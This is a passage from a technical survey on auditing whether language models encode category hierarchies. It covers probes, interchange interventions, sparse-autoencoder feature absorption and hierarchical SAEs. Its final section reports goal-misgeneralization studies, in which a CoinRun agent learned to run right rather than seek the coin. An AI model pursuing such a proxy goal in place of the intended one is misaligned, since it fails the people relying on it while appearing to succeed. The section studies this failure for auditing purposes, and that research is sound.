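These percentages equal 14/15 and 13/15, so the test set may have had only 15 pairs, in which case the two results differ by one answer. A score of 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 68% to almost 100%. The 93.33% is also the best result among several models, prompts and layers, and the maximum of many small tests tends to overestimate true accuracy. A separate evaluation set of 13 pairs contains only negations, such as "idea" and "legs". A network that outputs zeros for every concept would get all of them right. It would also pass every "is a" test, just as a feature that never activates satisfies every subsumption.

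The algebra doesn't match Miyashita's description. The equation for "a is a kind of b", a ⊙ b = a, means that every bit active in a is also active in b, so the narrower concept can't have more active bits than the broader one. Yet the paper says that narrower concepts accumulate bits, with "stag beetle" having strictly more than "animal". Suppose "animal" is 1000 and "insect" adds a feature, giving 1100. Then insect ⊙ animal = 1000, which is "animal" rather than "insect", so the formula makes animals a kind of insect instead of the reverse. If bits stand for inherited features, the condition should be a ⊙ b = b.

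The first two relations are also the same operation. "A beetle has legs" and "legs are a kind of beetle" both require legs ⊙ beetle = legs. Description logic distinguishes them by using a role for the first, as in Beetle ⊑ ∃hasPart.Leg. Without roles, an auditor who found this pattern in the bits couldn't tell which statement the model was supposed to have encoded.

### Controls for a geometric test

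A convincing test of subsumption would start by running the whole procedure on a made-up hierarchy with the same group sizes and nesting, to measure how much of the result comes from whitening and averaging. It would also estimate the parent and the child from separate words, so that overlapping word lists couldn't produce a positive result. To test Dolphin ⊑ Mammal, one could fit the mammal vector to land mammals only, then check whether "dolphin", "dolphins" and "Dolphin" all project onto it as strongly as "horse" does.

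The false pairs should be chosen as carefully as the true ones. They should include reversals (Mammal ⊑ Dolphin), siblings (Dolphin ⊑ Seal) and close associates (Dolphin ⊑ Fish). A symmetric measure gives a pair and its reversal the same score, so it can't classify both correctly.

Word2vec vectors should go through the same test. If they do as well as the language model's vectors, the result is no evidence that the language model has learned more than which words appear together. The most useful words for this comparison are those that often appear near words for the wrong category, such as dolphins, bats and penguins. The test needs roughly 200 pairs for each method to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%.

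A model could pass all of these tests without using these directions when it answers a question about dolphins, and only causal interventions can rule that out.

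## Do language models use these relations when they answer?

Researchers may be able to read a relation from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to answer. An *interchange intervention* tests whether the model uses the relation. Researchers run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and save the source run's activations. They then rerun the base, replacing part of its activations with the matching part from the source. If that part carries the subject's category, and the model uses it, the answer about the category should switch to the source's while other answers stay the same.

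### Turning Amsterdam into a country

*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) builds a benchmark called MIOE around this test and applies it to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open language models with 36 layers each. The benchmark has two tasks, with data drawn from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org. In entity typing, the model names the class of an individual thing, as in City(amsterdam). This task covers 1,099 subjects in 54 classes. In subsumption prediction, the model names a broader class for a given class, as in Dolphin ⊑ Mammal. This task covers 1,113 subjects in 39 classes.

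In one example, the base is Amsterdam and the source is Australia. After the copying, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but still answer "Netherlands" when asked which country Amsterdam belongs to. *Cause* is the share of interventions that switch the category answer to the source's, and *Iso* is the share that leave another fact about the base unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

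The average of Iso and Cause is evidence that the method has separated the category from the other facts only if it is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly, so an intervention that changed nothing would have an Iso of 1 and a Cause of about 0, for an average of about 0.5. An intervention that replaced Amsterdam with Australia completely would have the opposite scores and the same average.

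### Choosing what to copy

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of selecting the part to copy:

- **SAE features.** They trained an SAE on the activations, picked the features that best predicted the class, and copied only those.
- **Masks.** They learned which individual entries of the activation to copy.
- **Subspaces.** They learned a set of directions and copied only the component of the activation along them.

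For a subspace, let z be the base's activation, z′ the source's, and W a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activation is

z + WᵀW(z′ − z).

If the base is z = (3, 1) and the source is z′ = (5, 7), a mask that copies the second entry gives (3, 7). Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 instead gives (7, 5), which has the source's sum, 12, and the base's difference, 2. Copying along a subspace can therefore transfer a quantity that is spread over many entries.

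The masks and subspaces also had a second version, trained to switch the category while preserving other answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on new subjects, using the best layer for each method.

| Method | Typing: Cause | Typing: Iso | Typing: average | Subsumption: Cause | Subsumption: Iso | Subsumption: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
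| Mask | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.334 | 0.431 |
| Mask, trained to preserve | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.440 |
| Subspace | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Subspace, trained to preserve | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |

The SAE and mask methods scored lower on average than an intervention that does nothing. Subspaces scored higher, but barely exceeded 0.5 for subsumption. Copying at four consecutive layers raised the best averages to 0.667 for typing and 0.565 for subsumption. The methods ranked in the same order on Qwen3-4B.

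A Cause score of about 0.5 is still well above chance, because a random disturbance would rarely make the model choose the source's class out of dozens. So the copied activations influence the model's category answers. The evidence that they carry the category separately is much weaker, particularly for subsumption, which matters most in an audit.

### Changing the category disturbs other facts

Zhang and colleagues call this partial disentanglement, and it makes causal tests of an ontology hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers that dolphins breathe air because it represents them as mammals. The auditor replaces the dolphin's category with fish and asks again. If the intervention also changes the model's answers about the dolphin's size and diet, a new answer about breathing may have come from those changes. Repairs have the same problem, since moving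 a misplaced concept to the right parent could damage correct information.

However, logic requires some of the disturbance. If every fish has gills, a dolphin that becomes a fish should gain gills. The facts that MIOE is meant to preserve for mammals include habitat, main food source and parent taxon, and an animal's parent taxon can hardly stay the same when it becomes a fish. A model that drew the right conclusions from the new category would lose points on Iso. A better benchmark would separate the facts that the category implies from those it doesn't.

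Results also varied a lot between classes. Airports, countries and currencies did well, while food, bodies of water and materials did badly. The direction of the change also mattered. In Qwen3-4B, giving a body of water the category of a food scored 0.711, but the reverse scored 0.042. Such scores can rest on as few as five examples of each kind, so the extremes are unreliable, but for at least 30% of the class pairs, the two directions differed by 0.2 or more. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method validated on average works for a particular axiom.

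### From child to parent across layers

Park and colleagues' right angles concerned only the last layer and single-token words. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the layers in between, with a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes the activation s of a child such as "Tokyo" at layer 12 and predicts the activation of its parent, "Japan", at layer 21:

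R(s) = Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the child's activation affect the parent's. An approximate inverse of the map turns "Japan" into a direction v_Japan in the space of child activations. The predicted parent of "Tokyo" is the candidate whose direction has the largest dot product with Tokyo's activation. *Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions.

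To test whether the directions affect answers, they subtracted one parent's direction and added another's at every layer:

h ← h + β|h|(v_France − v_Japan)

Here h is Tokyo's activation at a layer, and β, about 0.1, sets the strength of the edit. The edit adds a fixed direction instead of copying activations from a second run, as an interchange intervention does. *Causality* is the share of edits after which the new parent is more probable than the old one.

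The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen3 models and used places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The test branches were separate from the training branches, so a map trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania was tested on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.75 and causality 0.56, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for a standard linear classifier. Random directions of the same length had a causality of only 0.0014, so the extracted directions clearly influence answers.

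The edits are less precise than a causality of 0.56 suggests, because an edit counts as a success if the model merely ranks "France" above "Japan". The intended parent ranked first among all the answer choices in only 31% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit in Llama 3.1 8B to items that belonged to neither parent, 21% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Description logic would also express "Tokyo is part of Japan" with a role rather than as a subsumption. The organisms are closer to the dolphin case, and their causality ranged from 0.65 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.12 in Qwen3 14B.

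Using a single map for all five domains lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.66 and lowered causality more, from 0.56 to 0.36. Maps trained on one domain and tested on another often still identified parents, but edits made with them mostly failed. An auditor who validated a method on places might therefore read an animal taxonomy correctly, but the directions they find might have little effect on the model's answers about animals.

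### Readable but ineffective

In Qwen3 14B, accuracy on organisms was 0.80, but causality was only 0.12. Sakata and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model encodes the relation but the extracted directions barely control the answer. The prompt also matters. These results used multiple-choice questions. With a plainer prompt that lists examples of the form "X is a Y", a baseline that averages the children's activations rose from 0.15 to 0.54 on the same model and domain. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a relation, since another prompt or method might have succeeded.

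Timing is another possible reason for failure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method reads the child's activation at layer 12, but edits restricted to layers 12 to 21 had a causality of only 0.04, compared with 0.40 for layers 1 to 10. By layer 12, the model had probably passed the relevant information on to later tokens. The information still at "Tokyo" was readable but hardly affected the answer.

### Moving Tokyo to France

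If Tokyo were in France, it would be in Western Europe and Europe. Sakata and colleagues tested whether models follow this chain by editing only the country and asking about the country, region and continent separately. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, as when China replaced Japan, the region and continent should have stayed the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, each did in 85% of cases. When all three levels should have changed, the new label overtook the old one in 30% of cases for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent.

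That pattern doesn't fit a model that infers the continent from the country. The continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in 30%, so in at least 33% the new continent scored higher than the old one but the new country did not. By these comparisons, the model placed Tokyo in both Japan and Europe. The direction for France probably includes something about Europe in general that is easier to change than the country. Sakata and colleagues note that their averages don't show that the whole chain changes together for any one item.

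### Do members inherit a category's properties?

One can also test whether a model uses a subsumption by checking whether it draws the conclusions that follow from it. If Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and all mammals have some property, then all dolphins have it. If the property is invented, the model can't have memorized the conclusion.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four open models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. With negative examples chosen by a similarity measure based on human judgments, the models answered correctly for 79% to 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But they were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two concepts were more similar (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68). Similarity is sometimes a poor guide, since on that measure a bee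 is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

They then used interchange interventions to look for the part of the activation that represents "B is a kind of A". Copying the best subspace had the predicted effect in 80% to 85% of cases overall, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where taxonomy and similarity favored opposite answers. With a similarity measure based on word senses, the drop was much smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%. Some of the drop may come from the models' wrong answers on the harder pairs.

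A learned subspace has many adjustable numbers, so it might create an effect that the model's normal computation doesn't have. Rodriguez and colleagues checked for this by training subspaces to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". These subspaces always did worse than the original ones, which suggests the originals reflect something already present in the model.

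A model that doesn't extend "birds are daxable" to penguins may still be logically consistent, because general statements can have exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested how vision-language models handle such statements. The two models that reliably passed preliminary tests of recognizing categories and interpreting "all" and "some" treated them much as people do. They were most likely to extend a new property to a particular bear after reading that "all bears" have it, less likely after "bears", and least likely after "some bears". An auditor testing strict subsumption should therefore write "all mammals" rather than "mammals", which allows exceptions.

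### Are the answers transitive?

If a model accepts that golden retrievers are dogs and that dogs are mammals, it should also accept that golden retrievers are mammals. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an early test with BERT, in which Lin and Ng found that when a classifier got both links right, it got the combined relation right about 80% of the time. A logically consistent reasoner would get it right every time. The failures could come from the classifier or from BERT's representations.

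Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, test constraints directly on the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. They first convert these into probabilities that each continuation is acceptable, then compute the probability P(F) that a logical formula F holds, treating the individual predictions as independent. Because some formulas are easy to satisfy by luck, they correct for P₀(F), the probability if every prediction were a coin toss:

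ρ = (P(F) − P₀(F)) / (1 − P₀(F))

A model violates the transitivity rule only when it accepts both links and rejects the conclusion, which is one of eight combinations. Answers chosen by coin toss therefore satisfy the rule 87.5% of the time. A model that gives each of the three statements a probability of 0.9 satisfies it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.919, but its ρ is only 0.35.

Current pre-trained models did poorly across the tests, which included negation and mutual exclusivity. Larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones. A model that denies that golden retrievers are dogs also gets a perfect ρ of 1, so an auditor has to check that the model accepts links like this one.

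### When answers and activations disagree

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found that language models' answers and activations agreed in a controlled experiment. They continued training existing models on ordinary text mixed with facts about eight invented entities. The entities formed a hierarchy that the text never stated and that could be inferred only from the properties they shared. When the models learned that one entity had a new property, they also gave that property a higher probability for the entity's closest relative than for entities in other categories. Clustering the activations of one model, OLMo 2 1B, recovered the hierarchy exactly. Without the shared properties, the difference in probability disappeared.

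The answers and the activations therefore probably reflect the same learned grouping, but Sobotka and colleagues didn't edit the activations to check whether the answers depend on them. This kind of generalization also goes beyond what an ontology entails. If robins have a certain bone, it's reasonable to guess that sparrows do too, but it doesn't follow logically. The generalization became weaker in larger models trained on the same data, perhaps because they memorized the individual facts faster.

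The activations can also be more accurate than the answers. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, GPT-4o, an older model, picked the right species for 63% of plant pictures but was right at every level of the taxonomy for only 36%. The researchers also examined the activations of open models with similar problems and found enough information to recover the hierarchy. The models may have failed to use it, or the probes may have learned to combine clues that the models never combine. Strengthening the correct parent's direction could help distinguish these explanations. If that corrects the answers, the model can at least use the information.

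A model's answers are sometimes more accurate than the relations found in its internal directions. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations for which a model had chosen the correct parent when asked, yet in Llama 3.1 8B their directions placed dolphins under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, and then under Fish. A reasoner with a biological ontology would report a contradiction. The extraction method may have made an error, or the model may have memorized "mammal" as the answer without connecting it to anything else. Telling the model that all mammals have an invented property and asking whether dolphins have it would help distinguish these explanations.

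The evidence that the model itself is at fault is strongest when its answers and activations contain the same error and correcting the activation also corrects the answer. Suppose a model answers that dolphins are fish, and its activation for "dolphin" lies closer to "fish" than to "mammal". If moving that activation toward "mammal" corrects the answer without changing the model's answers about unrelated facts, a mislabeled probe is an unlikely explanation.

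## When a broad feature stays silent, is the model or the extraction tool at fault?

Suppose an SAE trained on a language model has one feature for animals and another for elephants. An auditor tests Elephant ⊑ Animal and finds that the animal feature never fires when the elephant feature does, so the degree of the subsumption is 0. This could be a serious fault in the model, but it can also happen when the model represents every elephant as an animal and the SAE stores that information outside the animal feature.

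*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the term *feature absorption* for cases where a broad feature fails to fire on some instances of the concept it seems to track, and a narrower feature fires instead. The narrower feature carries the broad concept's direction along with its own.

### Why sparsity rewards a silent feature

An SAE's encoder sets the strength of each feature by taking the dot product of the model's activation with that feature's encoder vector and replacing negative results with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and, in a standard SAE, the sum of the strengths.

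Suppose the model has a direction a for "animal" and a perpendicular direction e for "elephant", each of length 1. If we ignore everything else, the model represents a cat as a and an elephant as a + e.

The SAE could learn the two directions separately, using a for both vectors of the animal feature and e for both vectors of the elephant feature. On an elephant, both features then have strength 1. The reconstruction, a + e, is perfect, and the strengths add up to 2.

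Now change the animal feature's encoder vector to a − e and the elephant feature's decoder vector to e + a. On an elephant:

- strength of the animal feature: (a − e) · (a + e) = 1 − 1 = 0
- strength of the elephant feature: e · (a + e) = 1
- reconstruction: 0 · a + 1 · (e + a) = a + e

On a cat, the animal feature has strength 1, the elephant feature has strength 0, and the reconstruction is a. The reconstructions are still perfect, but an elephant now needs only one active feature, and its feature strengths add up to 1.

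Chanin and colleagues also consider everything in between, with encoder vector a − δe and decoder vector e + δa for δ from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of strengths is

p(elephant) · (2 − δ) + p(other animal).

If 5% of inputs are about elephants and 20% about other animals, the average total feature strength per input falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore favors absorption whenever elephants occur at all. Some SAEs require decoder vectors to have length 1. The elephant feature then needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the combined strength of 2 that the animal and elephant features have without absorption. Other SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strengths. Training also favors absorption in these SAEs, because an inactive animal feature leaves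 room for another feature to be active.

In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues with four known directions, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader one, so the broader feature did not fire when both were present. When the narrower direction occurred without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader feature fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

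A subsumption check would rank these two simulations in the wrong order. It would measure a degree of 0 in the one where the subsumption held without exception and about 0.95 in the one where it had exceptions.

Absorption could also hide real faults. If a model wrongly represented dolphins as both mammals and fish, the dolphin feature might absorb both directions. Neither the mammal feature nor the fish feature would then activate on dolphins, so the disjointness axiom would seem to hold.

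### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a spelling task, where the right answer is always clear. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with features from a public collection of SAEs. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

Feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

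Setting feature 1085 to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S". After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's vector, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore had the information and was using it, though an auditor who looked only at feature 6510 would have concluded otherwise.

To measure how common this is, they first find the main feature or features for each letter. There can be more than one, since an SAE may split a concept, for example into lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent. A word counts as absorbed if one other feature affects the model's answer far more than any other does and its vector points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025). The absorption rate is

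absorbed words / words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. The measured rate is probably too low, because it excludes words where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorption. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later position in the prompt.

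Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much measured absorption depends on the tool. Their SAE uses small groups of directions instead of single directions, because some concepts don't fit on one line, such as the months, which Mistral-7B represents in a ring. They report less absorption than in standard SAEs, but the amount varied with the settings. In one layer of GPT-2, average absorption ranged from 7.7% to 17.8% for first letters and from 5.1% to 78.9% for families of related concepts. With 30 directions active at once, shrinking the groups from six directions to two lowered first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised concept-family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. The language model stayed the same, so an auditor could get a very different number of broken subsumptions just by changing an SAE setting.

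### Other reasons for silence

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether absorbing features represent subconcepts of the broad feature, as the elephant example suggests. Of the 7,067 absorbing features they checked in 31 SAEs, none had an extension inside the broad feature's. That largely follows from the definition, since an absorbing feature fires where the broad one is silent. About half the tokens on which these features fired didn't start with the letter in question, which is more informative.

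One feature responded to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic" and "RestController". It accounted for 306 of the 682 test tokens that the S feature missed. An auditor who saw only examples like "stasis" might label it "starts with st" and test whether it falls under "starts with S". The feature would fail this test partly because of absorption and partly because the label was wrong.

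Absorption explained only 19% of all the tokens missed by the features matched to letters. Some very sparse SAEs had no feature for the letter. In other cases, the model was partly responsible. The probe correctly classified 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the main feature missed, but only one of them was absorbed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the other 83 misses to the model, which encodes the first letters of these verbs only weakly.

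Another test used 58,104 subsumptions that are true by definition, such as that every token starting with "st" also starts with "s". It matched each concept to the smallest feature that covered at least 70% of the concept's tokens. The narrower concept's feature was nested inside a different, broader feature for the broader concept in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both concepts got the same feature. In 29%, the two features weren't nested, and in 30%, no feature covered enough tokens.

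The matching rule caused some of these failures. In one SAE, the feature for "w" was smaller than the one for "t" and covered enough of the tokens starting with "tw", so "tw" ended up under "w". But the rule doesn't explain all of them, because lists such as weekdays failed to nest under groups such as time in 60% of cases, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size.

### When several children merge into one parent

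*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean that an SAE replaces the features for several narrow concepts with a single feature for their shared direction, so the elephant feature disappears and the animal feature fires. Chanin and colleagues use the term for cases where the animal feature stays silent while the elephant feature fires.

Their theory gives each child concept the vector v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and α is the size of the specific part. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If k children are present at once, the activation is k copies of v plus the k specific parts. The SAE pays λ for each active feature, plus the squared reconstruction error, and has two options:

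- With one feature per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk.
- With only the parent feature, the specific parts are lost and the cost is λ + α²k.

The parent feature alone is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

Suppose a text activates elephant, lion and giraffe together, so k = 3, and α = 0.5. The threshold for λ is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with three child features and 1.25 with the parent alone, so merging gives the lower loss. At λ = 0.3, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so separate features are better. With only one child present, merging always increases the loss, because it adds an error without reducing the number of features.

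In simulations, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulations compared the same two options as the prediction did. When the researchers trained actual SAEs on simulated data, 12 of 16 matched the prediction closely.

They also tested SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of WordNet nouns. They measured how much better the SAE's vectors matched a family's parent direction than its children's directions. On held-out families, this gap followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. Randomly grouped nouns didn't reproduce the result. However, adding a child's direction to the model's activations favored the parent category as much as adding the parent's direction did, so the experiment can't show that one particular feature plays the role of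 the parent.

If child concepts merge into a shared feature, an auditor has no separate elephant feature for testing Elephant ⊑ Animal. Matching both "elephant" and "animal" to the shared feature would make the axiom hold automatically.

### Firing together is not enough

Researchers usually look for hierarchies among SAE features as Grandien and colleagues do, by measuring how fully one feature subsumes another. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure *activation coverage*.

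Cao and colleagues found pairs of features with perfect coverage but unrelated meanings. One feature fired on 20% of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, yet most of the more specific features counted as its children. Another feature fired on words such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. A feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child because the time feature fired faintly on those words. A higher threshold would probably have excluded that pair.

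Cao and colleagues therefore add a *reconstruction condition*. They train a probe to detect when the child feature fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. With d_child and d_parent for the two decoder vectors, the score is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent).

The score is high only if both features help rebuild the child's concept. The time feature scored well with its real children and poorly with the political one.

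Absorption shows that a parent-child relation can hold in the model without coverage. In the elephant example, coverage is 0 even though the model represents every elephant as an animal. Cao and colleagues' conclusion that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for the relation is therefore reasonable only as a definition for features. The reconstruction score might reveal a relation that coverage misses, because the animal vector a still has a cosine of 0.71 with the elephant's activation, a + e. The score would be less useful if the probe learned to separate elephants from other animals, because the probe's direction would then be closer to e alone.

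### Hierarchies that the tool imposes

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each child feature to a parent and sets the child's strength to zero whenever the parent is inactive. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues use a similar rule in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). Each of their broad features has its own small SAE, which contains 16 or 64 narrower features and runs only when the broad feature is active. For example, their feature for marriage has narrower ones for engagement and divorce. Both designs showed less absorption than a standard SAE on the first-letter test.

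However, as with the built-in hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues tested, passing the check is not evidence about the model, because these subsumptions would hold even if the SAE were trained on random numbers. Muchane and colleagues also allow only one narrow feature per broad feature to be active at a time, which makes all siblings disjoint. If an input involved both engagement and divorce, the SAE could still activate only one of the two features.

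The model's activations influence which narrow features end up under which broad ones, so it would be worth investigating if "dolphin" landed under "fish". But the placement often reflects a shared topic rather than one thing being a kind of another, as with "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area" in Muchane and colleagues' results. Also, as in Keser and colleagues' tree, nothing can fall under both "mammals" and "fish".

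In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) impose human concepts directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained an SAE with 100,000 ordinary features plus six reserved ones. Each reserved feature stands for one relation in a small ontology, such as birth city, university or employer. During training, they gave the SAE labeled questions and rewarded it for making the correct reserved feature stronger than the other five.

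In layer 6, this produced a perfect match between features and relations on the training questions, and 91.2% accuracy on questions with new wording. But the training discouraged the reserved features from firing together, much like a classifier that must pick a single label. If the "birth city" and "employer" features never fired together, that would therefore not be evidence about GPT-2.

Some of the other results are evidence about GPT-2 itself. In layer 0, the same training reached only 16.5% on new wordings, about the same as guessing among six relations, so labels alone couldn't create information that wasn't accessible there. In layer 6, Yang and colleagues could also change which question the model answered. When they added the direction for a different relation, the model gave that relation's correct answer in 85% of cases. For example, it named someone's major when asked where they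 went to college. The SAE's training objective doesn't guarantee this effect on the model's output.

### Checking the same axiom with other tools

To find out why the animal feature doesn't activate on elephants, an auditor can collect the inputs where this happens and test them with two other tools.

One way to check is to train a supervised probe for "animal" at the same layer. Its training examples should include many animals but no elephants. Otherwise, the probe could learn to recognize elephants separately and fire on them even if the model didn't group them with other animals.

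The other is a second dictionary, the set of features learned by another SAE. Another SAE of the same type might absorb the same direction, and one with a built-in hierarchy would pass the test automatically. A Matryoshka SAE is a better choice. It trains nested sets of features, and the smallest set has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so a broad feature in that set can't rely on a narrow one outside it. This encourages broad features but doesn't force the animal feature to fire on every elephant, so the SAE can still fail the test. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and standard SAEs had the worst.

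| Animal probe | Animal feature in the second dictionary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | The first SAE absorbed or split the concept |
| fires | silent | Both SAEs absorbed it, the model encodes it weakly, or the probe detects something else |
| silent | silent | The model may not represent these elephants as animals |
| silent | fires | The probe generalizes poorly, or the second feature is broader than "animal" |

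The auditor should also check how high the probe's score is. A score barely above the threshold may mean the model encodes the concept weakly, as with the Indonesian verbs.

When the probe fires but the second feature is silent, the auditor can adapt the experiment with "short" by removing the animal component from the elephant feature's vector and asking the model a question that depends on elephants being animals. If the answer changes, the model was probably using information that the elephant feature had absorbed.

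Suppose the elephant feature fires on 200 inputs and the animal feature is silent on 80 of them, so the degree of Elephant ⊑ Animal is 0.60. The probe fires on 76 of those 80, and the second dictionary's animal feature fires on 70. All three detectors of "animal" are therefore silent on at most four inputs. Any such inputs are the best candidates for a fault in the model, and the auditor can inspect them by hand.

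## What can a violation reveal about misgeneralization?

If neither absorption nor another extraction error explains a violation, the model may have learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. Such a rule can fit all the training data and still fail on new inputs, a problem researchers call misgeneralization.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned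 to go right, because doing so had always led to the coin in training.

This is hard to see from the success rate alone, because an agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

More varied training levels reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a lot. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

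### Test inputs that separate the coin from the wall

The CoinRun agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the remaining reward. Suppose an auditor treats a high estimate as the concept NearReward and tests the axiom NearReward ⊑ NearCoin. The axiom holds at the end of a training level because the coin is there. Langosco and colleagues made almost this comparison, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The axiom therefore fails wherever a level ends without a coin.

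The auditor would find this only if the test levels include some where the coin is not at the end. If only 2% of them do, even a critic whose output doesn't depend on the coin satisfies the axiom to a degree of about 0.98, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.95 will miss the problem. If the coin is always at the end, "near the coin" and "near the end" are true in exactly the same states, so no axiom can distinguish them.

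The same problem arose with color and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In every training maze, "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" described the same object. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

A violation also doesn't reveal what the model learned instead. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. An auditor who examined only the critic would have correctly concluded that something was wrong, but would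 have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Finding the cause of a violation

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that a rule violation doesn't always mean the network has an error, because the rule or the concept detectors may be wrong. An auditor can test the possible explanations in the following order, starting with the easiest to check.

1. **The axiom is wrong.** Apply it to labels that people gave the same inputs. If those labels break the axiom about as often, the axiom needs changing. This matters most for rules that a program has extracted from data. For example, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, had a program choose rules about photographs of faces from 702 candidates. It chose five, including that everyone is young and that anyone wearing heavy makeup has gray hair.
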